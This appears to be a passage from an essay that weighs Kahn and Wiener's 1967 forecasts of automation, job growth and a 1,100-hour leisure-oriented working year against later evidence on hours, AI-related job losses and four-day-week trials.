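The last three groups together rose from about 30 per cent of jobs in 1967 to 40 per cent in 2000 and 46 per cent in 2025. These groups include cleaners and security guards as well as lawyers, so the true quaternary share is smaller, but it has clearly grown.

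Kahn and Wiener overestimated how much government would contribute to job growth. It supplied only about 14 per cent of the net growth in jobs between 1967 and 2000, and its share of all jobs fell slightly. Most of the growth came from private employers, including hospitals and consultancies. Kahn and Wiener also inferred that private business would stop being the main source of innovation. The computer industry is a large counterexample, although it drew heavily on public research.

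### How lost jobs come back, and when they don't

Suppose 100 people each sort 10 parcels a day for a daily wage of $100. A parcel then costs $10, and customers pay a total of $10,000 a day. Then a machine lets each worker sort 20 parcels a day. Labour now costs $5 a parcel, the machine adds $1, and competition brings the price down to $6.

If customers still sent 1,000 parcels a day, 50 workers would be enough. At the lower price they send 1,400, which takes 70 workers. They now pay $8,400 instead of $10,000, which leaves them $1,600 to spend on other things, enough to employ 16 people elsewhere at the same wage. The $1,400 spent on machines pays for another 14 people to build, program and repair them, which brings the total back to 100.

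The example works out so neatly because every dollar in it ends up as somebody's wage. In the terms of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the machine has a "displacement effect" on the sorters. Cheaper output has a "productivity effect", which raises demand for parcels and for everything else. New tasks for people, such as programming the machines, have a "reinstatement effect".

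The total can fall short in several ways. Customers may hold on to the $1,600, perhaps because they fear a recession, leaving only 84 jobs. Kahn and Wiener had this danger in mind. A government can respond by cutting taxes, spending more or lowering interest rates. *Rage against the machine* (2017) makes the same case for the current wave of automation and also calls for far more training. Training matters because the 30 new jobs may be in another city or need skills the sorters lack, so there are vacancies and unemployment at the same time.

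Demand policy and training both fail if machines can also do the new work. If machines build and repair the machines and make whatever customers buy with their $1,600, the money goes to the machines' owners and the other 30 jobs never appear.

### What AI has done to employment so far

The best evidence of an effect on jobs concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers since generative AI came into wide use. In a revision with data to June 2026, they estimated that this group's employment was 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of less exposed young workers (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Experienced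 workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job loss.

Critics objected at once, as Fortune (2026) reported. A common objection is that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The 2025 estimate allows for shocks that hit a whole firm, which partly answers this. The gap has also kept widening for years since rates rose. Goldman Sachs now sees effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

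Still, 19 per cent is a relative figure. If employment of less exposed young people grew by 10 per cent, a fall of 11 per cent in the exposed jobs would produce it. Some of the young people missing from exposed occupations may be working in other ones.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 60,000 a year, compared with the two million Kahn and Wiener allowed for in an economy with fewer than half as many jobs. American employers lay off about 1.6 million people in a normal month, so companies have attributed roughly one layoff in 300 to AI.

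The count misses people whom firms decided not to hire, and they probably account for most of the effect in this labour market. Goldman's own model, which covers more than announced layoffs, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. The count also depends on what companies choose to say. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. A change in AI's ability to replace workers can hardly explain a thirtyfold drop in five months.

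Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than its usual trend would predict. The difference between the two numbers is weak evidence that AI has created jobs on balance, because the construction figure is an estimate rather than a headcount and those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, the same as the average for 2000. It fell by a tenth of a point that month, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because about 178,000 people left the labour force, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The labour force shrank by a million over the year. Rainey quotes an economist who thought the economy was at or near full employment and running out of workers. Wage growth fits that view poorly, because employers who are short of workers usually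 have to pay more, but wages rose by 3 per cent while prices rose by 3.7 per cent.

The low rate offers little comfort, because only a quarter of American workplaces used AI at the time of Goldman's December count and firms tend to automate during downturns. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Goldman's finding that the share of Americans in routine jobs fell in each of the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards. Goldman expects AI to displace up to 9 per cent of workers eventually, with larger effects from 2028. Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection excluded depressions, the conditions in which automation does the most damage to employment.

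### If AI can do the new jobs too

Past machines were good at particular tasks, and the people they displaced could move to work the machines could not do. A sufficiently general AI might learn the new work as quickly as people do, and more cheaply. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The five-year limit falls in 2030, so an unemployment rate of 4 per cent does not yet refute the forecast.

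Amodei has since described another possibility, that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 per cent. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar reply to the pessimists. Lichtenberg reports that Narayanan compares work to a sandwich in which the meat is shrinking and the bun is growing, meaning that there are fewer core tasks and more checking and supervision around them. That describes programming now, where faster coding has left people with more to review. But AI is getting better at checking too, so the reply is convincing only while some necessary part of the work needs a person, whether because AI does it badly or because customers and courts want someone to be responsible.

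Another reply from economists is based on comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, computing power is limited, so it makes sense to use it where AI's lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it does not cover pay. If $2 of computing power can do an hour of someone's work, no employer will pay much more than $2 an hour for it, so people would have jobs that they could not live on.

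According to Andrioni, Kahn and Wiener discussed computers that might equal or surpass human intelligence and creativity, and that might learn until their own programmers no longer understood them. They thought the computer was more likely to remain an important tool, and their argument about jobs depends on that. Their remedy for automation was to keep demand growing, which works when employers need more workers to fill more orders. If a machine can replace the worker, an employer can fill the extra orders by buying more computing power.

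## The shorter working week and the leisure society

Growing demand was one way to keep people in work as machines took over their tasks, and cutting everyone's hours was another. Kahn and Wiener expected hours to fall anyway, because people who earn more per hour can afford to work less. The idea was already familiar. *Work time reduction* (Spencer, 2026) recounts that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that continued growth would bring a fifteen-hour week by 2030.

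### From productivity to a 1,100-hour year

Kahn and Wiener admitted that since the war Americans had taken very little of their productivity growth as leisure. If that continued, the full-time working year would fall only from 2,000 hours to between 1,700 and 1,900. But they thought people would probably start taking more of the gain as free time again. Hours might then drop well below 1,500, "possibly even below 1,000".

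In Kahn and Wiener's scenario for a "leisure-oriented society", people work 1,100 hours a year over 147 days and have 218 days off. Later accounts usually describe this as a four-day week of 7.5-hour days, with 39 working weeks and 13 weeks of holiday. These figures match the scenario if ten public holidays are added. The 13 weeks of holiday (91 days), 39 three-day weekends (117 days) and ten public holidays add up to 218 days off. The remaining 147 days, at 7.5 hours each, come to 1,102.5 hours.

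Shorter hours use up part of the growth in income. The table shows how much more each worker would produce in 2000 than in 1965, first if productivity had grown by 3 per cent a year and then with the actual rise of about 85 per cent.

| Hours per year in 2000 | Output per worker, 3% growth | Output per worker, actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (no change) | up 181% | up 85% |
| 1,800 (post-war trend) | up 153% | up 67% |
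| 1,600 (middle scenario) | up 125% | up 48% |
| 1,100 (leisure-oriented society) | up 55% | up 2% |

Kahn and Wiener expected productivity to grow fast enough for people to work 1,100 hours a year and still have a much higher income. It grew more slowly, so people could have worked those hours only by living on roughly a 1965 income.

The scenarios also assume very different choices about how much of the productivity gain to take as leisure. According to The New Yorker's *No Work No Play* (2005), American working hours fell by almost a quarter between 1900 and 1950. At that pace, a 2,000-hour year would have shrunk to about 1,640 hours by 2000, so the 1,600-hour scenario is a return to the older trend. The 1,100-hour scenario requires hours to fall by 1.7 per cent a year, about three times as fast, which would take up more than half of a 3 per cent annual productivity gain. Even optimists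 had assumed a smaller share. In the 1950s the journalist Daniel Seligman, quoted in Angry Bear's *May Day*, expected people to take 40 per cent of the gain as leisure, which would have meant a working year of about 1,300 hours.

Kahn and Wiener may have taken their figures of 1,600 and 1,100 working hours a year from the political scientist Sebastian de Grazia, whose work they cited. He had forecast an average week of 31 hours by 2000, or perhaps only 21, according to a 1967 newspaper article in Gizmodo's *16 hour work week by year 2020*. Over 52 weeks, the annual figures come to about the same weekly hours.

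Veal points out that Kahn and Wiener gave no evidence that people's choices would change so much. Their nearest thing to an argument is a comparison with Rome, which Andrioni describes. They wrote that the number of Roman holidays rose from 76 a year under Augustus to 176 by Nero's death in AD 68, as peace and prosperity weakened the Romans' "moral fibre". They inferred that a post-industrial society would also put its gains into leisure. The comparison is poor evidence, because the figure of 176 matches the days of games in a calendar from AD 354 and so may belong almost three centuries later. Most people in the empire were also farmers or slaves, whose work did not stop for the games.

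The New Yorker wrote that Kahn had "prophesied" the four-day week and thirteen weeks of holiday. That overstates his confidence, since the book presents the 1,100-hour working year as one plausible scenario. But Kahn and Wiener did call a shift towards leisure probable.

### Who would work, and what the others would do

Andrioni reports that about half the workforce in the leisure-oriented society would work normal hours, a fifth would work longer, and another 20 to 30 per cent would work only now and then, to pay for their leisure. Normal hours in that society would be little more than half those of a 1960s job. Some of those who worked longer would want the money, while others might see the extra work as a duty because their output would help support everyone else.

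Kahn and Wiener expected an "effective floor" under income and welfare to protect people who did not work, but they said little about how it would operate and set no level for it. Granter's *A dream of ease* (2008) notes that they expected more generous welfare but did not explicitly propose a guaranteed minimum income. *The Futurists*, a 1966 *Time* essay, put the yearly income of a non-working family in 2000 at $30,000 to $40,000, but attributed this only to "one estimate". It also credited Kahn with foreseeing "wholesome degeneracy", a phrase that he and Wiener applied in *Daedalus* to the culture of coastal California.

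Kahn and Wiener expected work to lose its moral importance for many people. Some would hate it, some would see it as an interruption of their leisure, and others would still find their purpose in it. They also feared that affluence would bring a loss of purpose, which they called alienation. Young people from prosperous families, with nothing to struggle for, might turn to drugs, crime or radical movements. People living on welfare might feel that they had no part in society, and the lower middle class, resenting the cost of supporting them, might turn against civil rights. Granter says that Kahn wrote little about social polarisation, but these passages describe it.

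Kahn was blunter in public. In August 1967 the New Zealand Press Association's *Year 2000* reported his view that the leisure Americans would have by 2000 could be "catastrophic". He called the American with leisure "a man at loose ends" who would need a generation longer than a European to adjust.

Kahn's remedy was the "gentleman", whom he defined in a Tufts University lecture, also called *The Year 2000*, as someone with many skills that are hard to acquire and of no practical use. The book suggests that 70 or 80 per cent of people might become gentlemen and devote themselves to pursuits such as chess, music and languages. By 1976, as Veal notes, Kahn had dropped the idea of a leisure-oriented society but broadened the term "quaternary" to cover gourmet cooking, hunting, gardening and conversation.

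Some of the ills he feared appeared among people without work. The economist Alan Krueger found in 2017 that nearly half of American men aged 25 to 54 who were outside the labour force took pain medication every day. But many of these men were ill or disabled and few were rich, so the finding is weak evidence that affluence causes alienation.

### Annual hours since 1967

The figures below cover both part-time and full-time workers. They are approximate, and published series for the same country can differ by a hundred hours.

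| Annual hours per worker | 1967 | 2000 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,900 | 1,850 | 1,800 |
| Germany (West Germany in 1967) | 2,000 | 1,450 | 1,350 |
| France | 2,050 | 1,550 | 1,500 |

The American figure for 2000 is within the range that Kahn and Wiener got by extending the post-war trend. Full-time workers, whom they had in mind, worked slightly longer hours. The New Yorker reported that the average American had four weeks off a year, including public holidays, and 48 weeks of 40 hours make 1,920 hours. The simple extrapolation was therefore nearly right, and the forecast was wrong where Kahn and Wiener departed from it.

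Europeans cut their hours far more than Americans did. By 2000 the average German worked less than 1,500 hours a year, a level Kahn and Wiener had thought possible for Americans, though part of the fall came from growth in part-time work. French and German workers produced about as much per hour as Americans, so they had taken free time in place of the extra income Americans earned. Kahn was right that Europeans would take to leisure sooner. But he and Wiener had singled out West Germany for its strong tradition of economic striving, and hours fell further there than in France or the United States.

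### Free time outside the working year

Leisure depends on how much time people spend cooking, cleaning and looking after children, as well as on their paid hours. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst used time diaries, in which people record what they do all day, to compare American adults of working age in 1965 and 2003. Leisure rose by six to eight hours a week for men, mainly because they did less paid work, and by four to eight hours for women, mainly because they did less housework. This substantial gain equals between five and ten weeks of holiday a year, but the 1,100-hour year would have freed about seventeen hours a week.

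The sociologist Juliet Schor had reached the opposite conclusion in *The Overworked American*. She estimated that the average employed American worked 163 hours a year more in 1987 than in 1969. The two accounts differ partly because they count different people. Schor measured the hours of people with jobs, whereas Aguiar and Hurst also included adults without one, apart from students and retired people. When a man of 45 stops working because of a bad back, average leisure among adults rises, but nobody still at work gains free time. A woman who moves from a part-year job to a full-year one works more paid hours, but her total work may not increase if she does less at home.

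The methods differ too. Schor relied on surveys that ask people how long they work, and people with long hours tend to exaggerate. Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014) cites a comparison with time diaries in which people who claimed to work 75 hours or more a week generally overstated their hours by about 25. Diaries are the better guide to total leisure, but Schor's figures do reflect a real increase in the paid work that many households supplied.

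The gains were also uneven. Fortune reports that highly educated men, whose pay had risen most, lost 1.2 hours of leisure a week between 1985 and 2007. Kahn and Wiener, by contrast, had expected the upper middle class to live like landed gentry.

More free time came at the start and end of working life. If a man starts work two years later than his father did and retires three years earlier, as American men roughly did between the 1960s and 2000, he works 10,000 fewer hours at 2,000 hours a year. Spread over his father's 48-year career, that is about 200 hours a year, as much as the post-war trend was expected to cut from the working year. Longer lives add more years of retirement. The change is larger over a longer period. Fogel, whom Wailes quotes, estimates that the typical male head of a household had only 1.8 hours of leisure a day in 1880 and more than three times as much by 1995.

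Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted earlier retirement and longer active lives, but they expected these in addition to a much shorter working year. Women's total paid work over a lifetime rose, and since 2000 American men have started to retire later again.

### Why Americans did not take the time off

Slow productivity growth explains why the 1,100-hour year was not achievable in 2000, but not why full-time hours barely changed. American workers produced 85 per cent more per hour than in 1965, so they could have worked 1,600 hours a year and still had almost 50 per cent more income.

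The simplest explanation is that workers preferred more goods to more free time. When pay rises, people can afford more leisure, but each hour off also costs them more in lost earnings. John Kenneth Galbraith pointed out in 1967 that American industrial workers' real earnings had nearly doubled in thirty years while their week had stayed about the same. He blamed advertising and planned obsolescence, and thought that many people would otherwise choose more free time. Granter describes the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt's similar argument that American business promoted a "gospel of consumption" from the 1920s because it feared that satisfied workers would choose to work fewer hours.

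Forecasters often overlooked the difference between what people need and what they want. The Roots of Progress quotes a calculation by the designer Buckminster Fuller that four million Americans, each working 364 hours a year, could meet the whole population's survival needs. Kahn said in his lecture that a hippie could live on $500 a year, which a post office job paid in a month. By his figures, many Americans in the 1960s could already have had eleven months of leisure a year, but very few wanted to live on so little. Demand for goods therefore explains much of why Americans kept working long hours, but not why they worked more than Europeans, who also saw plenty of advertising and bought cars and televisions.

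Women's entry into paid work explains why families feel short of time. About 41 per cent of American women had or sought paid work in 1967, and 60 per cent did in 2000. A couple with one full-time job in 1967 might have had two by 2000, and so nearly twice the paid hours. But this cannot explain why the hours of a single full-time job stayed so long. Women's entry should have lowered average hours per worker, since more women than men work part-time. European women also took jobs in large numbers, so the change does not set the United States apart from Europe.

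Unequal wage growth is a stronger explanation. Veal cites research that American real wages were static between 1973 and 1990, so many workers had no raise to trade for shorter hours. This fits workers on low and middle pay, but not the highly educated men whose wages rose while their leisure fell. They may have taken less leisure because each hour off meant giving up more pay, or because they feared losing a promotion to a colleague who stayed late.

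The comparison with Europe suggests that taxes and institutions affect how long people work. In 2004 the economist Edward Prescott argued that Europe's higher taxes on work explained nearly all of the gap in hours, since Europeans and Americans had worked similar hours in the early 1970s, when their tax rates were closer. His calculation depends on people responding to taxes far more strongly than most studies of individual workers find. Scandinavia also fits his argument poorly, because taxes there are high and a large share of people work.

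Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote gave more weight to unions and labour law. European Union law guarantees at least four weeks of paid holiday, while American federal law guarantees none. Such rules give workers time off that they could not get individually. A worker who would give up a fifth of her pay to have Fridays off can rarely arrange it, because employers set hours for whole workplaces. American employers also pay for health insurance per employee, so one employee on long hours costs less than two on short ones.

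This last explanation seems to account best for why rich countries diverged, and demand for goods seems to explain why none of them reached 1,100 hours. Kahn and Wiener paid little attention to bargaining and law. The French sociologist Joffre Dumazedier made much the same criticism in 1971, calling Kahn's forecasts "too linear and also too optimistic" because they neglected social and cultural factors.

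### Four-day weeks and AI

In July 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour* published the largest trial so far of a shorter working week, by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues. It covered 2,896 employees of 141 organisations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. The organisations spent about eight weeks cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time, then reduced hours for six months without reducing pay. The researchers compared these employees with 285 at twelve companies that did not change their hours.

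Average hours in the trial fell by about five a week. Burnout declined, and job satisfaction and health improved, most for people whose own hours fell by eight or more. About 90 per cent of the organisations kept the shorter week afterwards. But the organisations had volunteered, so they were probably the ones that could shorten the week most easily, and employees reported their own results. The trial is good evidence that people like a shorter week on full pay, but much weaker evidence that an average employer could afford one.

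A firm that cuts its working week from five days to four without cutting weekly pay spends 25 per cent more on each hour of work. At the recent American productivity growth rate of 2.2 per cent a year, offsetting this increase would take about ten years if employees took the whole gain as time off, or about twenty-five if they took 40 per cent of it that way, as Seligman assumed.

Several business leaders expect AI to speed up the move to a shorter working week. Bill Gates suggested in February 2025 that people might work two or three days a week. In November, Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase guessed that the working week would fall to three and a half days within twenty to forty years, and Elon Musk said work would be optional in ten to twenty years. Eric Yuan, head of the video-call company Zoom, expects firms to adopt three- or four-day weeks. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia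 also thinks a four-day week is possible, but he expects people to be busier because AI will let them pursue more ideas.

American history supports Huang more than the others. Spencer likewise argues that neither technology nor voluntary trials will shorten hours much without pressure from workers, unions and the state. Workers have usually exerted that pressure by threatening to withhold labour that employers needed. If AI can replace them, the threat loses its force just as shorter hours become affordable.

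Senator Bernie Sanders wants a law that gives employees the gains from AI as a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, which would help only people who still have a job. Musk predicts a "universal high income" but has not explained who would pay for it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the idea of people living on government benefits in an AI economy as a left-wing fantasy.

A large American experiment gives some idea of how people would respond to such an income. Between 2020 and 2023 the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. A permanent income might have a larger effect, but the effect here was far smaller than the withdrawal from work that Kahn and Wiener imagined for up to 30 per cent of the workforce.

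Donors paid for that experiment, but a national scheme would need taxes. Kahn and Wiener expected the working middle class to pay for the income floor and to resent it. If AI greatly reduced paid work, there would be fewer wages to tax, and most of the money would have to come from the owners of the AI systems and the companies that use them. Those owners would be fewer and richer than Kahn and Wiener's taxpayers, and better able to move their profits abroad.
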